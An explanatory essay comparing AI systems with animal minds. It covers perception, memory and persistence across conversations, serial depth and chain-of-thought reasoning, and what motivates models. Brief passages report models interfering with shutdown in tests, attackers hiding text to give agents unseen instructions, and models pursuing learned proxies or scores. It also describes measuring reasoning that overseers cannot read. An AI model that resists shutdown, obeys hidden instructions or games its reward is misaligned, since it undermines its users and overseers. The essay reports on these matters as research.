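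Missing visual information only partly explains these failures. In 2025, Stephanie Fu and colleagues reported that several models did much worse than their own image encoders, the parts that turn pictures into vectors, on tasks such as matching points between two pictures. The information had reached the models, but they did not use it well. This may also explain the extra stripe, if the models' tendency to give likely answers outweighed what the image showed. Developers have since replaced all the models behind these results, though the International AI Safety Report still listed counting objects as a weakness in February 2026.

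### Acting to find out more

A language model that summarises a document in its context window is close to what Ay and Löhr call a passive observer, which can sense but not act. Ay and Löhr still attribute an umwelt to a passive observer because it can make distinctions. But the model cannot distinguish between two documents that differ only on a page it never receives.

An agent could open the missing page. Its tool calls let it distinguish states of the world that it couldn't tell apart from its first input, just as the tick can tell an animal from a rag by dropping onto it. Some of the agent's work also has the form of a functional cycle. A coding agent runs a program, receives an error message, changes a line in response, and runs the program again. If the change fixes the error, the message that prompted it no longer appears.

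Ay and Löhr also consider a "blind actor", which acts but senses nothing, and say that it therefore has no umwelt. An agent that could only send emails, with no way of receiving a reply or an error message, would be in much the same position. It might have large effects on the world, but it would not know what they were.

A chatbot without tools is somewhere between a passive observer and an agent. It can get new information by asking the user a question. Writing out "berry" letter by letter helps it count the letters, but this only rearranges information the model already has.

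One model can therefore have different umwelts in different agents. An agent that receives a web page as text may get different words from one that receives a screenshot. White text on a white background is invisible in the screenshot, but the agent that receives text can read it like any other sentence. Attackers have used such hidden text to give agents instructions that their users can't see.

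### Does an umwelt need a living thing?

Von Uexküll would have objected to most of this. He argued that an animal is more like a machine's operator than like a machine. *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (Ziemke and Sharkey, 2001) explains that he saw machines as following rules built in by their makers, whereas an organism grows from a single cell according to its own plan. Parts of his case now look weak. He believed that living tissue has a special life-energy, and his account of machines doesn't fit neural networks, which learn rules that nobody writes down.

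Ziemke and Sharkey have a better objection. Engineers have built a robot that follows the song of a male cricket, as a female cricket does. The female does this to mate, but the robot has no such purpose, and only the people watching it can judge whether it has succeeded. On this view, a signal is part of a creature's umwelt only if it matters to that creature, and nothing matters to the robot.

Emmeche (2001), in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, considers the argument that anything with a functional cycle has an umwelt. Even Elmer, an electronic tortoise that Grey Walter built around 1950, would then have one, because it sensed light and obstacles and moved accordingly. Emmeche replies that, by the same argument, the governor that keeps an engine at a steady speed would have one too. That is hard to believe, because he defines an umwelt as a world that its owner experiences. He also argues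 from shared ancestry, much as de Waal does, which supports crediting other animals with experience but not robots.

If an umwelt has to be experienced, a language model must be conscious to have one. But Ay and Löhr's version covers only what a system can distinguish, partly by acting. It is reasonable to say that an engine governor has an umwelt in this sense, though it contains little besides the engine's speed. Soma and Herstad use the concept similarly in *Turning Away from an Anthropocentric View on Robotics* to describe a robotic lawnmower.

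Von Uexküll's own method gives this wider use some support. He wrote that researchers don't ask how butyric acid smells to the tick, and only register that it serves her as a signal. But he added that the acid is a signal because it is biologically significant to her, and Ziemke and Sharkey find that kind of significance missing in robots. The wider concept is good enough for comparing what different systems can tell apart, but it doesn't show that anything matters to them.

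It also can't explain why a system receives some signals and not others. The tick's sensitivity to butyric acid makes sense because she needs blood and mammals give off the acid. A language model's tokeniser has no such connection to what the model will need. Developers normally fix it before training starts, and it joins "e" to "r" only because they often appear together. When this turned out to make counting letters difficult, developers mostly kept the tokeniser and gave models ways to work around it.

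## How do AI systems remember, and do they persist through time?

A coding agent can use an error message only if it still has access to the message when it makes its next change. Like people, AI systems keep information in several ways, but these don't neatly match the kinds of memory people have. The differences make it hard to say what stays the same during a conversation with a chatbot, or whether the same thing is there when the user comes back the next day.

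### How people and scrub jays remember

Working memory holds the few things a person is using, such as the digits of a sum, and loses them within seconds if attention moves elsewhere. Long-term memory includes facts, skills and events. Memory of particular events, such as a certain afternoon in Paris, is called episodic memory. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France but have no episodic memory of learning it.

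A new memory of an event depends heavily on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. Over weeks or years, the memory comes to depend more on the cortex, a process psychologists call consolidation. Sleep seems to help. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that hippocampal cells active together while rats explored tended to be active together again when the rats slept.

In 1998, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested whether scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it, remember what they hid, where and when. Jays prefer wax worms to peanuts, but worms rot. Each jay hid one food in part of a tray of sand, hid the other food in another part 120 hours later, and searched the tray 4 hours after that. By then the worms had been buried for either 4 or 124 hours. Jays that had learned that worms rot searched for the worms when they were fresh and for the peanuts when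 the worms were old. They couldn't have smelled the food, because the researchers had removed it and changed the sand.

Another group of jays, for which the researchers had always replaced old worms with fresh ones, still looked for worms after 124 hours. This suggests that the first jays hadn't just forgotten where the older worms were. Clayton and Dickinson called the ability "episodic-like", because the experiment couldn't show whether a jay relives the moment of hiding a worm.

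### What an AI system stores

An AI agent has four main places to keep information.

| | What it holds | How long it lasts | Does use change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Facts, languages and skills learned in training | Until developers retrain or retire the model | Normally not |
| Context window | The text and other input of the current conversation | Until the conversation ends, or software cuts or summarises it | Yes, every new token adds to it |
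| Cache | Intermediate results for each token in the context window | Usually while the conversation is active | Yes, it grows, but old entries stay the same |
| Notes and databases | Whatever the model or its software saves | Until someone or something deletes it | Only when the agent writes to them |

The cache is the least familiar of these. Suppose a user called Ana tells a chatbot that she is allergic to nuts, and later asks it to suggest a restaurant. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* how her earlier remark can affect the answer. As the model processes each token, its attention heads store two lists of numbers in the cache: a key, which indicates what kind of information is there, and a value, which carries the information. When Ana asks about restaurants, the heads compute a query, compare it with all the stored keys and bring in the values whose keys match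 best.

In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens, or 64,000 links. Each link carries 128 numbers, for a total of about eight million. The cache that stores these numbers therefore holds much more data than the written conversation, but the model can recompute all of it from the same text, so software can delete the cache and rebuild it later.

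Recalling an event can strengthen or alter a person's memory of it, whereas an AI agent can reread a note without changing it.

A chatbot without a clock would fail the jays' test. If someone tells it where the worms and peanuts are and returns to the conversation later, the model's input is the same after 4 hours as after 124, unless the software adds the time to the context window. An agent with dated notes could pass easily by reading when each food was hidden and subtracting that from the current time. It would know what, where and when, as the jays do, but its method would be closer to reading a diary.

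### Is a chatbot like a person with amnesia?

In 1953, surgeons removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterward he could form almost no lasting memories of new events, a condition called anterograde amnesia, but he could hold a conversation and still knew much of what he had learned before the operation. A chatbot with no memory across conversations seems similar. It has old knowledge in its weights and recent remarks in its context window, but it starts each conversation with no trace of earlier ones.

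But Molaison could learn skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, and he improved over three days without remembering that he had practised. By contrast, a chatbot has the same weights after a thousand conversations as it had before the first. Developers may add a conversation to the training data for a later model, but as Shanahan points out, this happens too late to affect that conversation.

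The chatbot's memory is better than Molaison's in other ways. Its context window can hold several books word for word, far more than anyone's working memory, and a user can reopen a saved conversation a year later with nothing missing. But Molaison remembered his childhood, whereas a language model usually can't identify when or where it came across a fact. Its knowledge from training is more like anyone's knowledge that Paris is in France than like his early memories.

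Notes can make up for some of what a chatbot lacks, but they are also a weak point. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) draws on neurological cases to argue that human identity survives brain damage because it depends on several things, whereas an agent's identity depends on a single store of memories. The military veteran who couldn't recall his own past, for instance, still had family and friends to tell him about it. The contrast is slightly overstated, since an agent that loses its notes loses what it knew about Ana but keeps everything that training put into its weights, including its usual manner.

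### The same model with a better memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and remember them, and is scored on how efficiently it acts compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how OpenAI's newest model did in September 2026 when connected to the games through each of two programs, called harnesses.

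The standard harness carried forward only the notes that Astra chose to write down, and Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The other harness used OpenAI's own context management, which also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. With it, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. These scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but the gap was almost as large when both harnesses used the maximum setting, with scores of 62.7 and 98.6 per cent. With OpenAI's context management, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

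OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. The model could see its past moves but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

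OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its score suggested, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then found a large gap with Astra too. Neither comparison gives separate scores for the two changes, so they don't show how much each contributed. People automatically keep their own thoughts between moves, so OpenAI's set-up is closer to how people played. ARC Prize still prefers the standard harness for comparing models from different companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it.

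### Long contexts and learning after training

A fact can be in the context window and still have no effect on the answer. In 2025, Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid one relevant sentence in long texts and asked questions that shared almost no words with it. The text might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o was right 99.3 per cent of the time with short texts but only 69.7 per cent with texts of 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its official limit. Newer models handle much longer texts, but OpenAI says that a fuller context window can slightly impair performance, which is one reason to summarise.

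A model could also learn from use by changing its weights, which researchers call continual learning. The main obstacle is that new training alters the weights that hold older knowledge and can erase that knowledge. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly used this problem to explain why the brain needs to consolidate memories. On their theory, the hippocampus stores an event immediately and then replays it many times among older memories, so the cortex can learn it gradually without losing them.

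Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried something similar in 2025. Their model read a passage, wrote study notes and trained on them. It could then answer 47 per cent of questions about the passage without seeing it, up from 32.7 per cent. But as it trained on more passages, it gradually forgot earlier ones. In early 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said there was a good chance that someone would solve continual learning within a year or two, according to Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* (2026). If he is right, the column about use in the table above will need changing.

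### Pausing between words

Shanahan thinks that language models' relation to time is one of the strangest things about them. After a model produces a token, an operator can pause the computation, use the hardware for something else and resume a week later without changing what the model writes next. An operator can also return to an earlier point and continue in a different direction, keeping the original continuation intact. Nobody can pause or rewind a child's brain like this while she catches a ball, because it has to keep up with the ball.

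Such a system, if it had experiences at all, might seem to live only in separate instants. The psychologist William James compared such a consciousness to a glow-worm's spark that lights up one point and leaves everything else dark. He thought human experience is more like a saddle, wide enough for us to look back to what has just happened and forward to what is coming.

Shanahan resists the glow-worm conclusion. Every token a model produces depends on the conversation so far, and the model's whole task is to predict what follows, so nothing in its design rules out a present that includes some of the past and future. He also doubts that there must be a fact about which picture is right. People might one day decide to call such a system conscious and still find that questions about how it experiences time don't apply to it.

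He does point out that what an animal perceives is usually much like what it perceived a moment earlier, whereas each token a language model processes can be quite unlike the last. He compares human experience to a string of similar pearls, and a language model's to beads of random colours. This seems to understate the continuity. Each forward pass can draw on the entire conversation, and only one token is new each time. If the thousands of earlier tokens count as part of the model's present, that present barely changes from one pass to the next.

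Shanahan's paper covers chatbots of early 2024 and deliberately leaves out memory across conversations, tool use, extended reasoning, and input other than text. Of these, tool use matters most for his point about pauses. If an operator pauses an agent for an hour while it is buying a train ticket, the ticket may sell out. If it has, the agent still has no sense of the missing hour, but it has evidence of the delay, which changes what it does next.

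### What is still there at the end of a conversation?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks chatbots create a "persisting interlocutor illusion", the false impression that someone is there throughout a conversation. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver, the next from Virginia and the next from Texas, with only the written record to connect them. He compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, each of whom can read the patient's notes.

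*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies that the comparison leaves out the shared weights. To match a chatbot, each new doctor would need the same brain and history of experiences as the last, and it is much less obvious that such a doctor would be a different person. The post also borrows David Chalmers's example of an online shopping cart, which runs on many computers around the world but is still real and keeps the things you put in it.

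In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers looks for something that could persist in the same way. As Beckmann and Butlin summarise his argument, the model is a poor candidate because it is an abstract set of numbers that stays the same while the conversation develops, and because it behaves very differently in different conversations. A particular machine is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may use many machines and one machine may serve many conversations. A "virtual instance", the model running on one conversation across whatever hardware is used, avoids both problems. But some services switch models partway through a conversation, which would create a second instance. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation's history from the one before.

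Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance. They argue that Birch overlooks the cache, which connects one step of a conversation to the next much more richly than a transcript could. A different model can't use the old cache and has to process the text afresh, so this connection breaks when the model changes. The difference is real but perhaps not decisive, because software sometimes deletes and rebuilds the cache for the same model too. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, raises a harder case, in which two models take turns producing single tokens. He expects the conversation would still make sense.

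In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the character is what persists. They begin with two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a bard. It helps to think of the queen as having desires, but nobody needs to credit her with a mind, because the player's mind explains everything she does. A chatbot's character is different, they argue, because the network behind it has no coherent psychology of its own. The user isn't just imagining the character either, as the castaway in the film *Cast Away* imagines a personality for his volleyball. If two users disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request, its answer will show who was right.

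They conclude that the character plausibly has beliefs and desires, on the view that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is the best way to predict its behavior. They don't claim that the character is conscious. The character can also survive a change of model, provided the new model can carry on its psychology. Their argument depends heavily on there being no player behind the character. If the network turned out to be an agent with its own goals, the chatbot's character would be in the same position as the queen.

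An AI agent can also lose its persona even when the conversation's transcript is continuous. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents that seemed to resume conversations appropriately but, when asked who was speaking, identified themselves as Claude, an AI assistant, instead of the persona they had been given. The study covers only one family of models and one set-up.

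### One conversation becomes two

Suppose on Monday Ana and a chatbot plan a trip to Lisbon, and the chatbot promises to suggest only restaurants that are safe for someone with a nut allergy. On Tuesday she copies the conversation. In one copy she changes the destination to Porto, and in the other she keeps Lisbon but adds a friend to the trip. Both copies "remember" the allergy and the promise, but neither contains anything that happened in the other.

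If the chatbot is the weights, it hasn't split, because the same weights were already serving Ana and everyone else. If it is a thread, there are now two threads with the same beginning. Both meet Chalmers' definition of a successor equally well, so neither is a better candidate for being Monday's chatbot. They can't both be identical to it, since they aren't identical to each other. Keeling and Street's view seems to give a similar result, with two characters, each psychologically continuous with Monday's.

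Derek Parfit discussed a human version of this case, in which surgeons transplant the two halves of one person's brain into two bodies and both patients wake up with that person's memories. He concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, and that it can matter even when there is no answer to which patient is the original. This conclusion suits Ana's case because she can expect both copies to keep the promise without deciding which of them made it. Shanahan similarly thinks nobody has to choose a single meaning for a chatbot's "I", which can refer to the model in one sentence and to the conversation in another.

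Suppose Ana makes a third copy and edits Monday's transcript to say that the chatbot recommended Madrid. The model will probably treat the recommendation as its own, though it never made it. By the definition Congdon quotes, an instance is a successor only if it receives the previous instance's history, so the edited copy doesn't strictly continue the thread. But by that standard the thread also breaks whenever software replaces a long history with a summary, as it did in the games that Astra played so well. People also forget most of what they said last Monday. It seems more reasonable to say that threads continue to different degrees, depending on how much of the history survives and how accurately.

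## How do speed, serial depth and parallelism shape thought?

When people say that AI systems think faster than we do, they could mean several things. Time per step is how long one operation takes. Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen in sequence because each uses the result of the last. Parallelism is the number of things a system does at once. An answer can also arrive later without any change in the work that goes into it, as when an operator pauses a chatbot for a week.

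Suppose eight numbers need adding up. One person needs seven steps. Four people can each add a pair, two of them can then add the four results in pairs, and one can add the last two. They still do seven additions, but the serial depth falls from seven to three. A fifth person wouldn't help. Adding twice as fast would halve the time without changing the depth.

### Neurons and chips

A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip runs through billions of cycles. The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the difference at a factor of about ten million. But a language model needs far more than one cycle to produce a token, because its chips must fetch billions of weights from memory and multiply by them. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second, or about 75 English words. A comfortable pace for a human narrator is 160 words a minute, so the model is about 28 times as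 fast.

In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the slowness of neurons to estimate the brain's serial depth. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, yet people can do complex tasks such as recognising an object in a few hundred milliseconds. That leaves time for only about a hundred steps in a row. Ordinary computer programs needed far more steps for such tasks, so Feldman and Ballard concluded that the brain must do a great deal in parallel.

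The largest language models have roughly a hundred layers, so a forward pass has a similar depth if each layer counts as one step. The comparison is loose, since a layer performs many operations and a neuron's response isn't simple either. A forward pass also stops at the last layer, whereas the brain's connections form loops, so a person can go on thinking silently after the first hundred steps.

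### Ten bits a second

People are much slower at acting on information than at sensing it. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Memorising a Rubik's cube to solve it blindfolded gives a similar rate. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder memorised one in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second.

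The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, but nearly all of that information has no effect on what a person does. Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap between what the eye takes in and what a person acts on to a change from parallel to serial processing. The visual system handles the whole scene at once, but even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and that why they can't is "a deep mystery". One explanation the paper suggests is that brains first evolved to steer animals towards food, and an animal can only go one way at a time.

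The figure of 10 bits a second is a rough average. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and up to 50 for recognising objects. The figure also depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder doesn't, because the text comes out the same. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the result for conscious tasks but thinks that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates.

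Evidence also suggests that the rate isn't fixed. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, argue that earlier claims of a constant rate were based on simple choices between a few options. They measured only the information people used to correct for surprises while tracking something with their movements, and found that this rate rose with the difficulty of the task. These objections could change the estimate a good deal, but they would have to raise it a hundred-million-fold to remove the gap between sensing and acting.

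A model writing 75 words a second produces about 375 bits a second, using the typist's measure of five bits a word. That is faster than human output, but this rate doesn't measure how many dependent steps went into each word.

### Following the ball

Each layer of a language model uses the results of the layer below, and nothing returns to the first layer until the model has produced a token. A longer prompt gives each layer more to do in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. A forward pass therefore has a fixed serial depth, however hard the question is.

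Suppose a ball is under the second of five cups in a row, and someone makes eight swaps: 2 with 4, 1 with 3, 4 with 5, 2 with 3, 1 with 5, 2 with 4, 1 with 3, and 3 with 4. The easy way to follow the ball is to write down its position after each swap: 4, 4, 5, 5, 1, 1, 3, 4. Each position takes one simple step to work out, but there are eight steps, one after another.

Someone who had to finish in fewer rounds could combine the swaps in pairs, working out where each pair sends all five cups, and then combine the results in pairs again.

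| Round | Swaps combined | Where cups 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 end up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 3, 4, 1, 2, 5 |
| 1 | 3–4 | 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 |
| 1 | 5–6 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 1 | 7–8 | 4, 2, 1, 3, 5 |
| 2 | 1–4 | 2, 5, 1, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 5, 3, 1, 2, 4 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 |

The last row shows that the second cup ends up in position 4, the same answer as before. This method takes much more work because it follows every cup, but it needs only three rounds. Sixteen swaps would need four rounds, and a thousand would need ten. A model could use its layers for these rounds, but it has a limited number of layers, so this method would not work in a single pass if the shuffle were long enough.

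Researchers believe that no other method would avoid the problem. With three or four cups there are known shortcuts that work at a fixed depth for any number of swaps, but nobody has found one for five. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, set out what models with the usual design, called transformers, can compute if they write intermediate tokens before answering:

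- With no intermediate tokens, they can't solve every problem that involves tracking a limited number of states, such as five positions of a ball. They also can't always tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.
- If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight at most. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where it would help.
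- If the number grows in proportion to the input, models can track any limited set of states, including the ball's position.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube, they can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps limited in the same way.

The limits in the first two cases depend on conjectures that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved. The results also concern inputs of unlimited length and slightly idealised models. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

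In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a puzzle like the one with the cups, in which the networks had to combine a series of rearrangements of five items. There were 60 possible final arrangements. Networks that wrote down the arrangement after every step were always right, even with 128 steps. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to less than 2 per cent, no better than guessing. Filler lets a model work on more positions in parallel, but it doesn't record intermediate results that later steps can use.

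Without written steps, networks with two, four and eight layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 rearrangements, respectively. That is many more than one per layer, so they presumably combined several at once. Training sometimes limited the networks more than depth did. Networks that wrote down only some of the intermediate arrangements did no better than guessing, although a network that can follow 30 rearrangements in one pass should have been able to skip writing down a few.

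### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

Developers can add depth without adding written tokens by running some of a model's layers repeatedly. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, did this with the model that preferred "glow sticks" to "jars" only after more repetitions. It has two layers at the start, four in the middle and two at the end. The middle four can repeat, each time taking in their own last result along with the original input. With 32 repetitions, the eight layers do the work of 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers. More repetitions improved the model's scores on reasoning tests, but scores levelled off sooner on problems that needed less reasoning. Geiping and colleagues hope that such loops can capture kinds of thinking that people find hard to put into words, such as spatial reasoning.

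This makes the model somewhat more like a brain, but *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every repetition adds to the waiting time and, with the usual way of storing results, uses more memory. According to He and colleagues, a fixed number of repetitions also still leaves a fixed depth. To follow a ball through any number of swaps, the model would need more repetitions for longer shuffles.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a way to measure how much reasoning a model's design allows between one readable point and the next. Their measure is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that can occur without passing through something people can interpret, such as a written token. For Google's largest Gemma 3 model, the chain is at most 11,662 operations long.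 If a model passed its internal state straight back to its first layer without turning it into a word, 1,000 such steps would give 1,000 times the depth of a single pass, according to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026).

A model's unreadable depth is the number of steps it can compute in sequence without producing anything people can read, so it depends heavily on what people can interpret. DiffusionGemma drafts a stretch of text and revises it over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper limit on its unreadable depth at 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can't interpret its intermediate states, but only 1.1 times if they can. These limits describe what the designs allow, and the models may use much less depth.

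In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how much models reason without writing their steps down. They used maps in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central point. They gave the model all the links in scrambled order and the end of one branch, and asked it to name the first stop on that branch. The model couldn't tell the branches apart by length, so it had to trace the links back to the centre.

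A tiny transformer learned to solve maps with branches three steps long without writing down the steps. GPT-4o, with extra training on the task, did detectably better than guessing on branches of up to five steps, and GPT-5.4, with a few examples in its prompt, did so on branches of up to seven. When models could write down the steps, they solved maps with twenty-step branches after very little training.

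Models seem to be limited more by finding a method than by carrying it out. Models trained on six-step maps never did better than guessing, yet some trained on five-step maps could then solve maps with up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small networks reached at least 15 steps by starting with easy maps and moving on to harder ones. OpenAI didn't offer extra training for GPT-5.4, so seven steps may understate what it could learn, and newer models may do better.

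Models do some unwritten planning in ordinary text too. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that some models had an internal pattern for a coming word such as "accountant", which led them to write "an" rather than "a" before it. Larger models were better at this, but even those with up to 14 billion weights seldom planned far ahead when completing rhymes. A person writing a couplet may also pick the rhyme first, so planning a word or two ahead isn't alien. Models are more unusual in how much their longer reasoning depends on writing, which is also why safety researchers want to read that reasoning.

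### Many copies at once

A developer can train a language model once and run thousands of copies of it at the same time. The copies have identical weights, but once they work on different tasks, each has information in its context window that the others lack. If one copy finds a broken file, the others won't have that information until it sends them a message, which takes up space in their context windows. Unlike human colleagues, though, one copy can start from a duplicate of another's cache and continue from the same point.

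In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes running 16 agents at once to write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a processor. Each agent claimed a job by adding a note to a shared folder. This worked well while there were many separate faults to fix. But when the agents tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, they all ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's work, so 16 agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the files, so the agents could work on different faults in different files.

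Copies can also work on the same question and vote on the answer, but shared errors limit the benefit. Suppose each copy is right 70 per cent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of five would be right about 84 per cent of the time, and a large enough group would almost never be wrong. But if every copy makes the same mistake on 15 per cent of questions, voting can't do better than 85 per cent, however many copies there are. Extra copies help more when something other than a copy can check the answers, as when a program is run against tests, because then only one copy has to be right.

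### Would a faster mind be a better one?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His example is a detailed computer simulation of a human brain. At 10,000 times normal speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.

In 1993, the writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. It seems unlikely, which suggests that a faster mind of the same quality just reaches the same limits sooner.

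The results on intermediate tokens show that this isn't true of every mind. A transformer with fixed weights can solve problems in many steps that it can't solve in one, if it can record its results and build on them. People can do this with notes and diagrams, but dogs can't. So a person who had a thousand years to think, or who could do that much thinking in a month, could probably solve some problems that nobody can solve in a lifetime. Speed wouldn't help with an idea they could never grasp, even with unlimited time.

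More steps also bring more chances to go wrong. If each step in an argument is 99 per cent reliable, an argument with 100 steps has only a 37 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. He and colleagues found a similar decline in accuracy when they described rotations of an object to Qwen3-32B, a publicly available model. Even with its full chain of thought, the model was right 62 per cent of the time after four rotations and 29 per cent after eight. A fast mind may gain little from extra steps if it can't catch its own mistakes.

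Thinking faster doesn't speed up the physical world. To a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours, a cup falling from a table would seem to take more than an hour to reach the floor. In a 2008 essay, Kevin Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as ageing, when progress also depends on experiments that take time. Suppose a project requires 100 days of thinking and 50 days of waiting for experiments. The fast mind would finish the thinking in about 14 minutes but still wait 50 days for the experiments, so it would complete the project only three times as fast.

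This objection is much weaker in mathematics or programming, where there may be little to wait for. In other fields, a fast mind could choose its experiments more carefully, simulate some of them and run others at the same time. But experiments also have serial depth. A thousand copies of a mind could oversee a thousand drug trials at once, but if the results of one trial determine what the next should test, the next has to wait.

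## What moves an AI system to act?

Speed and serial depth limit how much a system can think, but they don't explain why it acts. An animal's body explains much of why it acts. A thirsty dog looks for water, drinks and then stops. A language model doesn't get thirsty, yet it prefers some tasks to others, and in tests some models have interfered with attempts to switch them off.

### Thirst and set points

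Homeostasis is the process by which the body keeps quantities such as temperature, water and blood sugar near the levels needed for life, which biologists call set points. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) uses set points to explain motivation. It defines an animal's drive as the distance between its bodily state and its set points, and reward as the amount by which an outcome reduces that drive.

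Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. If its drive is the straight-line distance to the point where it lacks neither, the drive is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Drinking 4 units of water reduces the drive to 3, so the reward is 2. The same drink would give a reward of 4 to an animal short only of water. This fits evidence that a strong need makes it less rewarding to satisfy a different one, as when hungry animals are less interested in sex.

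An animal gains no extra reward by making itself thirsty to enjoy a bigger drink. If its drive is 5, satisfying all its needs now brings a reward of 5. If it first lets the drive rise to 9, it loses 4 and later gains 9, which also comes to 5. If rewards in the next period count for 10 per cent less, the total falls to −4 + 8.1 = 4.1. Keramati and Gutkin prove that when an animal discounts later rewards in this way, the behaviour that brings the most reward also best keeps its body near the set points.

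Animals can also act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals were given the same cue each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, each injection lowered their temperature less. On the ninth day they received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to warm up in advance.

But animals don't always work for what their bodies need. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use the taste and feel of water to estimate what it will do for the body. The estimate can be wrong, which would explain why animals seek out saccharin, a sweetener without calories.

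### What training leaves behind

Researchers can give artificial agents needs of this kind, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses them to model feeding. Ordinary language models have no such needs. The chips they run on need power and cooling, but a model normally receives no signal when either runs low.

Pretraining only makes a model better at predicting text. In much of post-training, people or other programs score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. AI researchers call this score a reward. Water is less rewarding to an animal that has had enough, but a correct answer usually earns a model the same score the thousandth time as the first. Scoring normally stops when training ends, so a chatbot in everyday use gets no reward for anything it writes.

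We can't conclude that a model trained this way is trying to get a high score. Suppose one model tries to help users, another tries to please them, a third tries to get high scores and a fourth just has useful habits. If all four give the same answers during training, they get the same scores, so we can't tell from the scores what moves each one. Their behaviour might differ only later, for instance when a helpful answer would annoy the user.

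In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a video game agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to run to the place where it used to get rewards, much as animals evolved a taste for sweetness that now leads them to saccharin.

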